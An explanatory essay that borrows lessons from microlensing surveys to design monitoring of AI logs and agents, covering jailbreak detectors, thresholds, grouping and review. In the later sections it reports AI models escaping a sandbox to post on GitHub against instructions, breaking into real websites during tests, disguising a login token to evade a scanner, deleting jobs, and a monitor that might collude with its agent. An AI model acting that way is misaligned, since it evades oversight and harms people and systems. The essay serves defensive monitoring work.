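How well a threshold limits false alarms depends on the harmless records used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the model, and the fifth uses only the text. The team first set each threshold so that 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions would trigger it. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. On a second set of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

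Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to around 5%, but it also lowered detection. For the same detector on Llama-2, average detection across twelve types of attack fell from 97% to 57%. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 42% detection on any model. Even 1% is 20 times the false-alarm rate Anthropic reports in production. These results come from research detectors tested on published attacks, so they are weak evidence about any company's own system, but the gap between curated and real prompts is a good reason to distrust a false-alarm rate measured on a benchmark.

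For one type of attack on Llama-2, the detection rate jumped from 11% to 100% when a looser threshold raised the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. The prompts in that set were near-copies with different endings, so their scores bunched just below the stricter threshold. When attacks are built from one template, a tiny change in the threshold can lose or recover all of them. The microlensing searches showed no such jump. Microlensing events vary smoothly in brightness, and doubling KMTNet's threshold would have lost 6% of the clear ones. An AI team should plot the detection rate against the threshold separately for each kind of incident, because an average over all kinds can hide a sudden change in one of them.

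### Using each record's own history

OGLE's first step passed one star in 15,000, and KMTNet's passed one in 75. Much of the gap probably comes from OGLE's years of baseline, though the searches also differ in other ways, including the camera faults and echoes in KMTNet's data. OGLE had watched 76 of the 112 fields for nearly eight years. The flatness test could remove a star if it had varied at any time outside the window around its bump. Mróz and colleagues credit this test with removing most variable stars and image artefacts.

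KMTNet's first season lasted about 250 days. A star that varies over several years may brighten and fade just once in that time, and Kim and colleagues had no sure way to tell it from a long microlensing event. OGLE had classified 40 of their 660 clear events and 54 of their 182 possible events as variable stars. For part of the 2016 search, the team removed another 49 variables by also looking at the following season.

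Accounts and applications have histories too, so a monitor could adapt OGLE's requirement of consecutive points and flag an account only if two exchanges in a row exceed the threshold. With the earlier numbers (one incident per million, 90% recall, 0.1% false alarms) and independent errors, recall falls to 81%, but precision rises from 0.09% to 45%.

However, the errors won't be independent. Suppose 1% of users work in toxicology or computer security, and 5% of their harmless exchanges trigger the monitor. These users would account for half of all false alarms, and they would pass the two-in-a-row test so often that precision would drop from 45% to about 3%. Excluding them, as OGLE excluded variable stars by requiring a flat baseline, would raise precision to about 76%.

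OGLE could do that safely because a lens is no more likely to pass in front of a variable star than any other star. But a dangerous request may be more likely to come from a toxicologist's account than from most others, so an AI company would do better to keep such accounts in the search and compare each with its own past. A security firm's hundredth request to scan a network would then score low, while its first request to disable a hospital's backups would score high. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also describes a middle course between acting on every alarm about a user and ignoring them all, using policies based on waiting times.

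For mistakes by agents, the application's history is probably more useful than the account's. An application usually runs the same instructions and tools thousands of times, so a run that suddenly deletes files or opens a network connection stands out even if the customer is new. The baseline has to restart whenever the developer changes the instructions or the AI company updates the model. Similarly, KMTNet let the level of the flat line differ before and after each change to its camera's electronics.

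A new account has no baseline, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days has only a month of baseline for older accounts. It could keep the monitor's scores for longer than the text, which would preserve a rough baseline with less private information. However long the history, comparing an account with its own baseline would miss misuse that had been steady since the first day. The account's scores would look flat, like the brightness of a star that a very slow lens magnified throughout the survey. A company that relies on changes from the baseline therefore also needs a fixed threshold, above which it reviews a record however normal the score is for that account.

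## Telling real events from look-alikes

Most false candidates come from real changes in the images, not from chance, so the survey teams have had to learn the common look-alikes and find a test for each. AI logs contain look-alikes too, and several of the astronomers' tests have useful counterparts for them. But a company would do real harm by copying the rule against repeats.

Mróz et al. and Viaña et al. describe most of the look-alikes below. Supernovae and light echoes are mainly a problem toward the Magellanic Clouds. Several tests use a difference image, made by subtracting a reference image from a new image of the same field so that only the changes remain.

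| Impostor | What happens | Test that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Variable star | The star itself pulses or throws off gas | Unsteady baseline, tiny amplitude, or a change of colour |
| Dwarf nova | A white dwarf pulls gas from a companion star and flares up repeatedly | More than one brightening, or a rise much steeper than the fall |
| Supernova | A star explodes in a galaxy far behind the Clouds | Lopsided light curve, sometimes with a galaxy visible at the spot |
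| Asteroid | A moving body passes close to the star on the sky | The extra light does not stay at the star's position |
| Light echo | Light from a supernova seen in 1987 drifts across the larger Cloud in arcs | Exclude the area around that supernova |
| Reflection | Stray light in the telescope brightens part of the image | Neighbouring stars brighten in the same images |
| Bleeding column | Charge from an overfull pixel spills along its column | A stripe in the difference image |
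| Diffraction spike | The telescope spreads a bright star's light into rays | Rays in the difference image |

### Shape, colour and position

The main test of shape is how well the magnification formula fits the light curve. Mróz and colleagues divided χ² by the number of measurements minus the number of fitted parameters. The result should be near 1 if the formula fits, and they rejected anything above 2. They applied this limit to the whole light curve and again to the measurements within one Einstein timescale of the peak, because a long, flat baseline can hide a bad fit at the peak. If 970 baseline points add an average of 1 to χ² and 30 points at the peak add an average of 10, the overall result is still about 1.3.

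A supernova can fit the formula roughly, since it also brightens once and then fades, but it rises faster than it falls. Tisserand, Le Guillou and colleagues, in *Limits on the Macho Content of the Galactic Halo*, tested for this in EROS data by letting the timescale change during the event:

tS = tE × [1 + S arctan((t − t₀)/tE)]

When S = 0, this gives the ordinary curve. The team rejected candidates with an S of 0.3 or more in blue light. At S = 0.3, the timescale one tE after the peak is about 1.6 times the timescale one tE before it.

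The colour test works because gravity bends red and blue light equally, so a lensed star should brighten by the same factor in both. A star that varies by itself usually changes temperature, and therefore colour. EROS needed this test mainly for "blue bumpers", bright blue stars that brighten slightly, often about 20% more in red light than in blue. In its search of six million bright stars in the larger Cloud, 152 light curves passed every test up to and including the fit to the magnification formula. The blue-bumper test removed 142 of them. It required stars in the suspect range of colour and brightness to reach at least 1.6 times their normal brightness in both colours, with a rise in red no more than 1.2 times the rise in blue. None of the 152 was a convincing microlensing event, so a good fit to the formula is far from proof of microlensing.

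Blending can make a real event fail the colour test. Suppose the lensed star supplies half the red light in its blended disc but only 30% of the blue, and brightens threefold. The disc then becomes twice as bright in red and 1.6 times as bright in blue. The rise in red (100%) is 1.67 times the rise in blue (60%), which is over EROS's limit.

The KMTNet team marks the catalogued star's position on the difference image and checks whether the extra light is there. If the light is elsewhere, the event may have happened to a faint star that is missing from the catalogue. But if a bright star lies exactly where the extra light is, the candidate is almost certainly caused by that star's own changes in brightness.

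### Echoes and how KMTNet groups them

Echoes come from the same blurring that causes blending. Software measures a catalogued star by adding up the light around its position in the difference image. When one star varies, some of its changing light falls inside its neighbours' measuring areas, so their light curves rise and fall with it. A bright variable star can affect neighbours many tens of pixels away.

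Kim and colleagues dealt with echoes through a procedure called friends-of-friends:

1. For each candidate, note the position, the peak time and the width of the best-fitting bump.
2. Treat two candidates as friends if they lie within 10 pixels (4 arcseconds) of each other and their peak times differ by less than 0.4 times the sum of their widths. For two ten-day bumps, the limit is eight days.
3. Put friends, and friends of friends, in the same group. Two stars 6 arcseconds apart are too far apart to be friends, but they join the same group if a star between them is a friend of both.
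4. Show the reviewer only the group's strongest candidate, the one with the highest Δχ².

KMTNet combined its 955,659 candidates into 385,565 groups, with an average of about 2.5 candidates in each. Most groups were small, but some had more than 100 candidates.

Some echoes remained after grouping. A reviewer can easily recognise a variable star from its clean light curve, but its echo is messier and may look more like an event. If the two are in different groups, the reviewer may reject the star and keep the echo. The KMTNet team therefore checks the position of the extra light even after grouping.

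A search can also flag the same star on several dates. KMTNet's daily alert search flags about 300,000 light curves. Automatic vetting cuts this to about 30,000 by dropping candidates that have many neighbouring candidates. The reviewer has already rejected roughly three-quarters of those within the past six days. When Viaña and colleagues collected examples to train a classifier, their first list of promising candidates had 4,183 entries but only 2,158 different stars because of these repeats.

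### Candidates that brightened again

Some variable stars go years between outbursts, and such a star can pass every test for a microlensing event. EROS-LMC-1, a candidate the EROS team published in 1993, roughly doubled in brightness. It did so again in 1998, 6.3 years after the first brightening, and the magnification formula fitted the second bump well too. A lens can cause two bumps if the source is a pair of stars, but Tisserand and colleagues put the chance of that below half a percent for so long a gap, and they withdrew the candidate.

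The star brightened a third time in early 2005. *The OGLE View of Microlensing towards the Magellanic Clouds. III* (Wyrzykowski, Kozłowski and colleagues, 2010) searched eight years of OGLE data, and this third brightening passed all the automatic cuts. The team rejected it only after matching the star to EROS's published candidate. An AI company could likewise keep a list of past candidates, with the verdict on each and the reason for it.

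MACHO-LMC-23 brightened in February 1995 and again in December 2001. Each brightening was nearly the same in red and blue, so the colour test could not have ruled out lensing. *Photometric Confirmation of MACHO Large Magellanic Cloud Microlensing Events* concludes that the star is much more likely to be variable, because lensing would require two different kinds of exotic lensing, plus either a bright lens or an unlikely chance blend.

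EROS later withdrew ten of the 11 candidates toward the Magellanic Clouds that it had used in its earlier results. Four had brightened again, three were supernovae, and three were slowly varying stars.

The MACHO team's estimate of the optical depth toward the Large Magellanic Cloud also fell from its initial value of 1.2 in ten million. *Large Magellanic Cloud Microlensing Optical Depth with Imperfect Event Selection* lowered it to 1.0 by giving each unconfirmed candidate a probability of being real instead of a yes or no. Wyrzykowski and colleagues then found three more bumps in the light curve of MACHO-LMC-7, about two years apart, and put the corrected figure at about 0.9.

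When there are very few events, the estimated rate can depend on how one of them is classified. OGLE's search ended with two events and an optical depth of 0.16 in ten million. One of the two may be a blue bumper, and without it the optical depth would be 0.05 in ten million.

### Impostors in AI logs

Red-team traffic resembles the light echo of the 1987 supernova because both produce many alarming signals and come from a known source. Wyrzykowski and colleagues dropped every star within 15 arcminutes of the supernova, and a company can similarly set aside its testers' accounts. Staff and red-team traffic caused nearly all the high-risk flags in Anthropic's search of old contractor transcripts.

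But real events also happen in excluded areas. Two of MACHO's events were visible in EROS's images, but neither reached EROS's candidate list. One lay in a defective strip of a camera, and the other was too close to a very bright star. In the UK AI Security Institute's runs, models acted against real internet targets during a test, so a search that excluded test traffic would have missed those actions. A company should search its testers' traffic separately for harm that the testers did not ask for.

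Security research is more like the blue bumpers, a recognisable population that sets off many false alarms. OGLE's search removed bright blue stars, while EROS kept them but required a stronger signal. EROS's approach is better here because security firms' accounts should stay in the search. For these accounts, the stronger signal could be an attack on a system outside the firm's agreed list of targets.

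A thriller can describe a poisoning at length without containing a usable recipe, so a reviewer should ask whether a fictional passage would still help someone do harm if the story were removed. For agents, the reviewer can also compare the text with the tool calls, which is roughly equivalent to observing in two colours. An agent's story about a wiped server produces alarming text without the matching command that a real wipe would leave in the record. This comparison isn't possible for ordinary chats, which have no tool calls.

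The position test applies almost directly to quoted text. The reviewer finds the words that raised the monitor's score and checks who wrote them. If a moderator pastes in a threat and asks whether it breaks the rules, the model did not write the alarming words. For agents, the reviewer also has to check whether the model acted on the words. A web page may contain a hidden instruction, and an agent that obeys it has caused harm even though someone else wrote it.

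### Grouping by template, account and cause

In AI logs, retries and copies of a single prompt can produce many flags. A user who resubmits a refused request 30 times may generate 30 flags, and a jailbreak that spreads on a forum may generate thousands.

Log records have no angular distance between them, so the company must decide when to link two flagged records. For copied prompts, it can remove names, numbers and other details that vary, then compare the templates that remain. For retries, it can link similar requests from one account within a few hours. Grouping by cause usually has to wait until someone has read a few records and found, say, that they all involve the same faulty tool.

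KMTNet's procedure needs some changes before it will work on logs. Friends-of-friends adds a record to a group if it is similar to any member, so it can build long chains. Thousands of coding runs that share most of their instructions might link into one group that also contains a single serious failure. Comparing each record with one central member of the group would prevent this.

Choosing which record to show also becomes harder. KMTNet can show only the strongest candidate because the others usually reflect the same change in one star. Copies of a prompt are separate events, and a model may refuse nine of them and comply with the tenth. The reviewer should therefore see the record with the most harmful reply or action, along with a few others chosen at random. Each copy the model answered may have harmed a different person, so the company should keep the full membership of every group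 even if staff read only a few records. (Failures that share a cause also complicate the statistics of any rate.)

### Harm has no formula

Without a formula for harm, a reviewer of AI logs mostly works by ruling out other explanations for a record, such as testing, fiction or quotation. A record that remains unexplained may or may not be an incident.

A company can write a partial signature for some kinds of incident. For example, an agent has wrongly wiped a database if it issued a destructive command, the command succeeded, and nobody had permitted it. Software can check the command and its result, but permission is harder to check because it depends on what the user meant.

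*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a case of this kind from OpenAI. A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request didn't make clear whether the macro should clear certain cells or remove entire rows. ChatGPT wrote one that removed rows, and the user reported losing all their data. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code would have had trouble recognising the incident, but the user's next message made it obvious.

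### Repeated failures are stronger evidence

The single-brightening rule works because a lens is unrelated to the star behind it. At 23 events per million stars per year, the chance that another lens will magnify the same star within eight years is about one in 5,400. A second brightening therefore nearly always means that the star is variable.

The causes of AI failures often persist. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because a tool's description is misleading, it will probably do the same for another customer. A search that discarded repeated failures would keep only the one-off failures and miss the faults most likely to do further damage.

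Repeated flags suggest a stable cause, but that cause may be in the monitor rather than the AI system. A monitor that wrongly flags one template will wrongly flag every copy of it. Reading two or three of the flagged records will often show whether the cause is the monitor or the AI system.

### Searches that start from something odd

Strict cuts also remove real events, including some that look unusual. In OGLE's field BLG660, only 64% of the known events met every cut. About half of the rejected events were ordinary ones with sources too faint to measure well. The others included events with noisy light curves, events outside the limits on peak time or impact parameter, and anomalous events that the standard curve could not fit.

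Some of the anomalous events come from pairs of stars, which can produce two separate bumps. OGLE's earlier search rejected these on purpose. *Automated detection and modeling of binary microlensing events in OGLE-IV data. I* (Oliveira, Poleski and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules to look for them. The new search allowed exactly two bumps and no longer required a good fit to the single-lens curve. It also left both bumps out of the baseline calculation, because a second bump had previously made the baseline look unsteady.

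To limit false alarms, they made other rules stricter. The main bump now needed at least five consecutive high points instead of three, or seven in the most frequently observed fields. Among more than 400 million stars, 463 had two suitable bumps, and fits to models of double lenses and double sources cut these to 119. Visual inspection removed 12 more, including three probable cataclysmic variables (the family that includes dwarf novae) and two echoes. The surveys' alert systems had missed 26 of the remaining 107 events.

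An AI company could run a similar second search, for example by dropping its list of known bad behaviours and looking for anything unusual, but only in runs where the agent did something irreversible. Wyrzykowski and colleagues also inspected a few hundred strong signals outside their main search by eye and found two more possible events. They left both out of their main optical depth estimate, which used only events from the automatic search. A company should investigate such finds as thoroughly as the rest, but count them separately.

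OpenAI starts from the user's reaction instead. It uses reasoning models to search past conversations, where users' settings allow this, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, quote the evidence, and group the problems by theme. Sheahan reports that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

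A signal that doubles the odds of a violation is useful, but it makes a weak filter. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, those conversations would contain just under 10% of all violations, and a search limited to them would miss the rest.

The method is better at finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to list. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same needless question. Most published examples are far less serious than the incidents a company fears most, but the deleted spreadsheet shows that the search can find real damage.

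The quoted-text error once led to the discovery of a possible scam, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". A user had asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging someone for a gift card, and the model that read the conversation mistook the distress in those drafts for the user's own.

Sheahan also tested the judging models on labelled examples from real traffic and red-teaming. GPT-5 did better than the older o3 and o1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. But the test set contained a higher proportion of problem cases than real traffic does, so precision in everyday use would be lower.

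Sentiment can also miss serious failures. Someone who gets effective help with a weapon has no reason to be upset, and an agent may run overnight with no user watching. For agents, a company could look for other signs that something went wrong, such as a customer restoring a backup or changing a password soon after a run.

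## Confirming candidates, and when to raise an alarm early

Automatic cuts and grouping shorten the list of candidates, but a person still has to decide what each remaining candidate is. KMTNet's 2015 search left 385,565 groups for a person to judge. Kim and colleagues describe how that review worked and later checked which real events it had missed.

### Three rounds of checking

The reviewer first looked at four plots of the strongest candidate in each group. Two covered the whole season, and two covered only the days around the bump. In each pair, one plot zoomed in on the brightness range of the fitted bump, and the other showed every measurement.

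The close-ups showed whether the bump had the right shape. The whole-season plots revealed most variable stars, which the program couldn't recognise because it fitted only the data near each bump. The team plotted every measurement because the program discarded the worst-fitting 10% of the data before scoring a bump, and that 10% would often include the sharp spikes that a pair of lenses can produce. A monitor's summary of a trajectory can leave out evidence in the same way, so a reviewer of AI logs needs to see the original record as well.

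The reviewer put each candidate into one of four classes: clear microlensing, possible microlensing, variable star or artefact. For AI logs, the last two might become "real behaviour that someone had authorised" and "monitor error". Keeping these two separate is useful because only a monitor error is a reason to repair the monitor.

Clear and possible events went on to a second round, which used the telescopes in South Africa and Australia. Extracting light curves from the Chilean images alone had taken three months on every computer the team had, so for the other two sites it processed only a small patch of sky around each candidate. It also removed the minimum score, so the program reported the best bump at each site, however poor. If the same bump appeared at the same time in all three sets of data, the reviewer could upgrade a possible event to a clear one.

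In the third round, the reviewer inspected difference images from near the peak and rejected a large fraction of the possible events and a handful of the clear ones. Most of the rejected ones were echoes of variable stars or bleeding columns, some too faint to see in an ordinary image.

Agreement between telescopes had not ruled these out, because it can show that a star brightened but not why. A fault in one camera affects only one site, but moonlight brightens the sky at all three and can cause bleeding on the same nights. A dwarf nova's eruption is also visible from all three sites.

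At the end, 857 groups were left as clear or possible events, or about one in 450.

### Mistakes by a tired reviewer

KMTNet's search missed 428 events that OGLE had announced in the same fields. The team re-examined one in 20 of them. It set aside three that lay in unprocessed patches of the images and judged 13 of the remaining 19 acceptable losses, mostly because the data were too poor. Three were borderline and three were clear failures.

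Two of the three clear failures were the reviewer's mistakes: labelling one real event as an erupting star and rejecting another that should have been marked "possible". The third event lay in a thin gap between two patches. Scaling up by 20 implies that the search lost about 60 detectable events, compared with the 660 clear ones it found. Kim and colleagues blame most of these losses on "operator fatigue" after reviewing hundreds of thousands of light curves.

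That conclusion rests on only two mistakes, and the true number of losses could plausibly lie anywhere from 20 to 150. But a separate check supports the same conclusion. Of 57 OGLE events that involved pairs of lenses, KMTNet had found 34 and missed 23. Nineteen of the missed events had too weak a signal to recognise. The reviewer had wrongly rejected three, or 8% of the 37 recognisable events the program showed, and the program had failed to show one recognisable event.

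The team responded by giving the reviewer less to read. From 2016 it automatically removed known variable stars, and from 2017 it also removed artefacts that a reviewer had already identified.

An AI company could copy this by suppressing only the record or template that a reviewer has cleared and continuing to search the rest of the account.

### Searching while the event is still happening

The 2015 search ran after the season ended, when the data already contained each event's rise, peak and fall. A live search has to identify an event from its rise alone. Astronomers still want live alerts because some observations are possible only during the event. A planet near the lens may disturb the light curve for an hour or two, and KMTNet observes most of its fields at most once an hour, so other telescopes have to observe the event more often. NASA's Spitzer space telescope, which observed some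 events from a different angle, needed at least three days' notice.

KMTNet's live search program is AlertFinder, which Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *The Korea Microlensing Telescope Network (KMTNet) Alert Algorithm and Alert System*, describe step by step:

1. Count the recent measurements that are at least 3σ above the star's median brightness. Here σ is the star's own scatter in an earlier season, so a restless star needs a bigger rise.
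2. Require ten such measurements in a row, or five in fields that the telescopes visit less often. The run can come from one telescope or any combination of the three.
3. Fit a line that is flat until some date and then rises, trying 16 dates from half a day to 90 days ago. It must beat a flat line by a Δχ² of 400, or 250 in the less visited fields.

The team knew these rules would miss some real events. But a person has to review the live candidates every day instead of once a year, so each false alarm is a greater burden. Misses also matter less, because the search at the end of the season can still find them. In tests, very few candidates below the threshold of 400 were recognisable, and the recognisable ones worth following up nearly always passed it within about a day.

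Viaña and colleagues give the numbers for a typical day:

| Stage | Light curves per day |
|---|---|
| Monitored | 500 million |
| Flagged by AlertFinder | 300,000 |
| Left after automatic vetting | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| New to the reviewer | 6,000 |
| Sent to image inspection | 200 |
| Announced as alerts | 20 |

One astronomer, Kyu-Ha Hwang, has done most of the reviewing. Reviewing 6,000 light curves in an eight-hour day would give him less than five seconds for each. Every candidate starts out marked "No", and he changes the mark on the ones that look real.

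The automatic vetting caps how many candidates each section of the camera can contribute. When a section exceeds the cap, the program keeps candidates in order of star number, which favours stars detected from Chile. That may not matter much for a daily alert service. If an AI company's review queue overflowed, it would do better to keep the highest-scoring records and a random sample of the rest, so that it could still estimate what it had left out.

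KMTNet grades live candidates as clear, probable, possible or not microlensing, and announces the clear and probable ones on a public page. It can change a probable event's grade as more data arrive, and it marks the change on the page. This lets the team announce events before it is certain of them. A company could grade and update its incident records in the same way.

### What LensNet's 87.5% means

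LensNet is a neural network meant to take over Hwang's first look at the light curves. It processes each telescope's measurements in order, along with conditions such as sky brightness, and estimates the chance that the candidate is real. Viaña and colleagues trained it on Hwang's own decisions from 2021, so it can't tell real events from false ones better than he did, except where his mistakes were random enough to average out.

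LensNet's classifications matched Hwang's on 87.5% of candidates that were not in its training data. But the team had built a roughly balanced set, in which he had passed about 60% of the candidates. In the live stream, he passes about 200 in 20,000, or 1%.

If LensNet were right 87.5% of the time on both kinds of candidate, each day it would pass 175 of the 200 that Hwang would pass, plus 2,475 of the 19,800 he would reject. Its precision would be 6.6%, compared with 91% on the balanced set. Only about 20 of the 200 become alerts, so if only those counted as correct, its precision would be under 1%.

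The team plans to use a stricter threshold, at which LensNet rejects over 99.7% of the bad candidates but keeps only 30% to 40% of the good ones. By the same arithmetic, it would pass about 70 good candidates and up to 59 bad ones a day, a precision of at least 54%. However, the test set contained only about 200 bad candidates, too few to tell whether LensNet passes 0.3% of them or 1%. At 1%, the precision would be 26%.

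The live stream is probably also harder than the test. The team left out candidates close to a real event, and real events that had not yet become clear, because their light curves would have confused the training, but AlertFinder will keep sending both kinds to LensNet.

Even if a live search rejects most of the good candidates, many of those rejections only delay detection. A brightening star that fails today may pass tomorrow with another night of data. A company monitoring an agent can count on another chance to catch a failure only if the agent needs several more steps to do its damage.

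### How OpenAI and Anthropic review their own agents

OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding agents works more like AlertFinder than like the 2015 search. It produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about 46 a week. IT Brief UK reports that these alerts went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

Anthropic's monitors work offline, on samples of its internal traffic. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 trajectories a week to researchers, according to rud.is.

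The two companies' reviewers therefore receive nearly the same number of cases, although the systems and their coverage differ. This may be coincidence, or each company may have tuned its monitors to produce as many cases as its staff can read carefully. If they have, the weekly count mostly measures the size of the review team. A reviewer with 50 trajectories a week is much less likely to tire than one with 6,000 light curves a day. The greater risk is that the automatic stages have already discarded a real failure.

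Both companies have had cases in which timing mattered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. An alarm in the first few minutes of that hour would have left time for a person to step in, whereas a daily review would have found the leak only after it had happened.

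thezvi notes that models in one set of cybersecurity tests at Anthropic had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and broke into real websites in three of them. Nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts. A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or one in 52. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the four known incidents again. The design is close to that of KMTNet's 2015 search, whose first threshold passed one star in 75. Anthropic's search came too late to stop any incidents, but it gave a much better idea of how many there had been, and Anthropic notified the people affected.

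A company needs both live monitoring and a regular search of completed trajectories. With live monitoring alone, it must either accept many false alarms or miss every incident that is hard to recognise at the start. If it also searches completed trajectories, it can focus live monitoring on incidents that someone could still interrupt.

### A second observatory for AI

KMTNet's other telescopes were useful because each observed the same event separately, with its own camera and weather. For AI logs, the easiest substitute for a second telescope is another model, but it may be the least independent option.

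OpenAI runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models. Anthropic's two monitors are different versions of Claude, and one reads only the model's output while the other also reads the prompt. These differences should help, but models from one company share much of their training. They are therefore likely to misread some of the same records, just as the Moon causes errors in the data from every KMTNet site.

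If a second monitor repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, requiring both to flag a record still leaves that 30%, however rarely the second monitor errs on other records. A company can measure this overlap by running both monitors on the same harmless traffic. A second monitor also doesn't help find incidents the first one missed if it overlooks the same ones. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, it might also share the agent's aims and deliberately fail to report the agent's actions.

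System records are better evidence of what happened than the text of a model's commands. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model whose commands kept hanging issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and never ran. Read alone, it would look like a serious incident, but the machine's records would show that it killed no processes.

The reverse happened at Anthropic with the sub-agent that deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered it, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. rud.is reports that the company thinks the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it because it has no monitoring record. Staff would have needed a transcript to see what the agent was trying to do.

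OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build agents on its models, tells them to treat a flag as a reason for review, not as proof. They should use their application's records to compare what the agent did with the work they intended. Those records may be their main evidence, because an alert includes at most a category of concern, and may lack even that for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain. Developers also have to check whether the agent stopped, because a notice that the system blocked a request doesn't confirm that it did.

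A company can also replay the task in a sandbox. OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases to test its new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. However, OpenAI warns that a replayed model won't always act the same way, partly because of randomness and partly because the rebuilt environment is imperfect.

A replay is a new event, whereas KMTNet's telescopes all recorded the same original event. If a model misbehaves in 20% of replays, it takes 11 replays to have a 90% chance of seeing the failure at least once, so a single clean replay gives almost no evidence about whether the original incident was real. If the failure does repeat, that is good evidence that the fault will recur.

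The person affected may know things that no log contains, such as whether they had given permission or whether the deleted files mattered. Their reports also provide a check on the monitor. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that this is weak evidence for the monitor if employees catch only the obvious cases. It adds that Anthropic's published tests with synthetic attacks don't show how many of the attacks would reach a human reviewer. It is still worth asking people. In February 2026, Anthropic listed reports from outside users as a channel separate from its automated monitoring, its security monitoring and its checks on proposed code changes.

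When a second source reports nothing, the reviewer has to ask whether it could have detected the event. Excluding 40 that OGLE had classed as variable stars, KMTNet's list had 620 clear events, and OGLE or MOA had issued live alerts for 483 of them. The team then checked a random sample of 18 events that neither survey had announced. For eight of them, OGLE had no measurements or too few to expect an alert. Six should have been easy for OGLE to detect, yet they still looked like real events in KMTNet's data. Similarly, the lack of a customer complaint is some evidence against a failure if the customer would have noticed it within a day, but no evidence if the agent was working on a server that nobody opens.

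### Acting before confirmation

Confirmation takes time, and the harm may continue in the meantime. Whether to act early depends on the cost of a wrong interruption, C, and the harm, H, that acting now would prevent if the candidate is real. If p is the probability that it is real, acting now is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + H)

For example, suppose an agent may be about to do $20,000 of damage. If a needless pause wastes $20 of someone's time, a 0.1% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify pausing. If the only available response is to suspend a business customer's account, and a needless suspension costs $5,000, the probability should be above 20%.

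A monitor with poor precision can therefore still be good enough to trigger a pause. OpenAI's newer monitor for long-running agents can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. False alarms still matter, because users who have dismissed 50 of them will probably not read the next one carefully.

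H also shrinks as the incident proceeds. OpenAI's monitor for developers works asynchronously, reviewing actions while the agent carries on, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. If a single command can do all the harm, as when an agent deletes a database, the company needs a check that runs before the command, such as human approval. After the deletion, there may be little left to prevent, so the reviewer can take the time to confirm what happened.

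LensNet offers some evidence about how early an alarm can be useful. Viaña and colleagues tested the network with part of each star's rise in brightness hidden. Over the first 40% of the rise, it improved most at separating candidates Hwang would pass from those he would reject, and over the last 40%, it improved most at distinguishing announced events from candidates that later failed image inspection. If AI incidents are similar, a monitor could often detect that a run had become unusual, which is enough reason to pause it, well before it could identify what was wrong.

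### The cost of looking repeatedly

Live monitoring has to cover the whole trajectory so far, because a harmful plan can consist of harmless-looking steps. In an example from OpenAI, a model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected a login token in its code and blocked it. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, neither of which would have looked suspicious alone, and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the complete token.

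A monitor that rereads a growing trajectory after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, as does one that scores each tool call separately. Most of the text is the same at each look, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly than it would if the errors were independent. For a standard statistical test that uses all the data so far and has a 5% false-alarm rate at any one look, that chance is about 14% after five evenly spaced looks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks keeps growing.

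AlertFinder has the same problem because it runs every weekday from about April to September and examines each star more than 100 times a season. It helps that AlertFinder requires a run of high measurements, so one noisy night rarely triggers it, and that it starts each search near the point where the last one ended.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) account for repeated looks by counting false alarms per conversation. A harmless conversation counts as one false alarm if the monitor flags it at any point. To set the threshold, they collect harmless conversations and record the most suspicious score each one reaches. They then choose a threshold that only a small share of those scores would cross. This accounts for the number of looks because each score is the worst from a complete conversation.

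Their simplest version also corrects for having a limited number of examples. If k of n harmless conversations would trigger an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, up to nine may trigger the alarm. This keeps the rate within the limit on average, over the different sets of examples that someone might have collected. A stricter version keeps it there with a chosen probability, such as 90%, at the price of missing more.

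The team compared this with a method that treats monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, at each step, bets that the conversation is harmful. The odds are set so that the stake doesn't grow on average if the conversation is harmless. The chance that a harmless conversation ever brings the stake to 20 is then at most one in 20, so a monitor that waits for 20 before raising an alarm keeps its false-alarm rate to 5%, however often it checks. In practice, the odds have to come from estimates of how scores behave at each step, which can be wrong. On one model's solutions to mathematics problems, a version of the betting method exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%.

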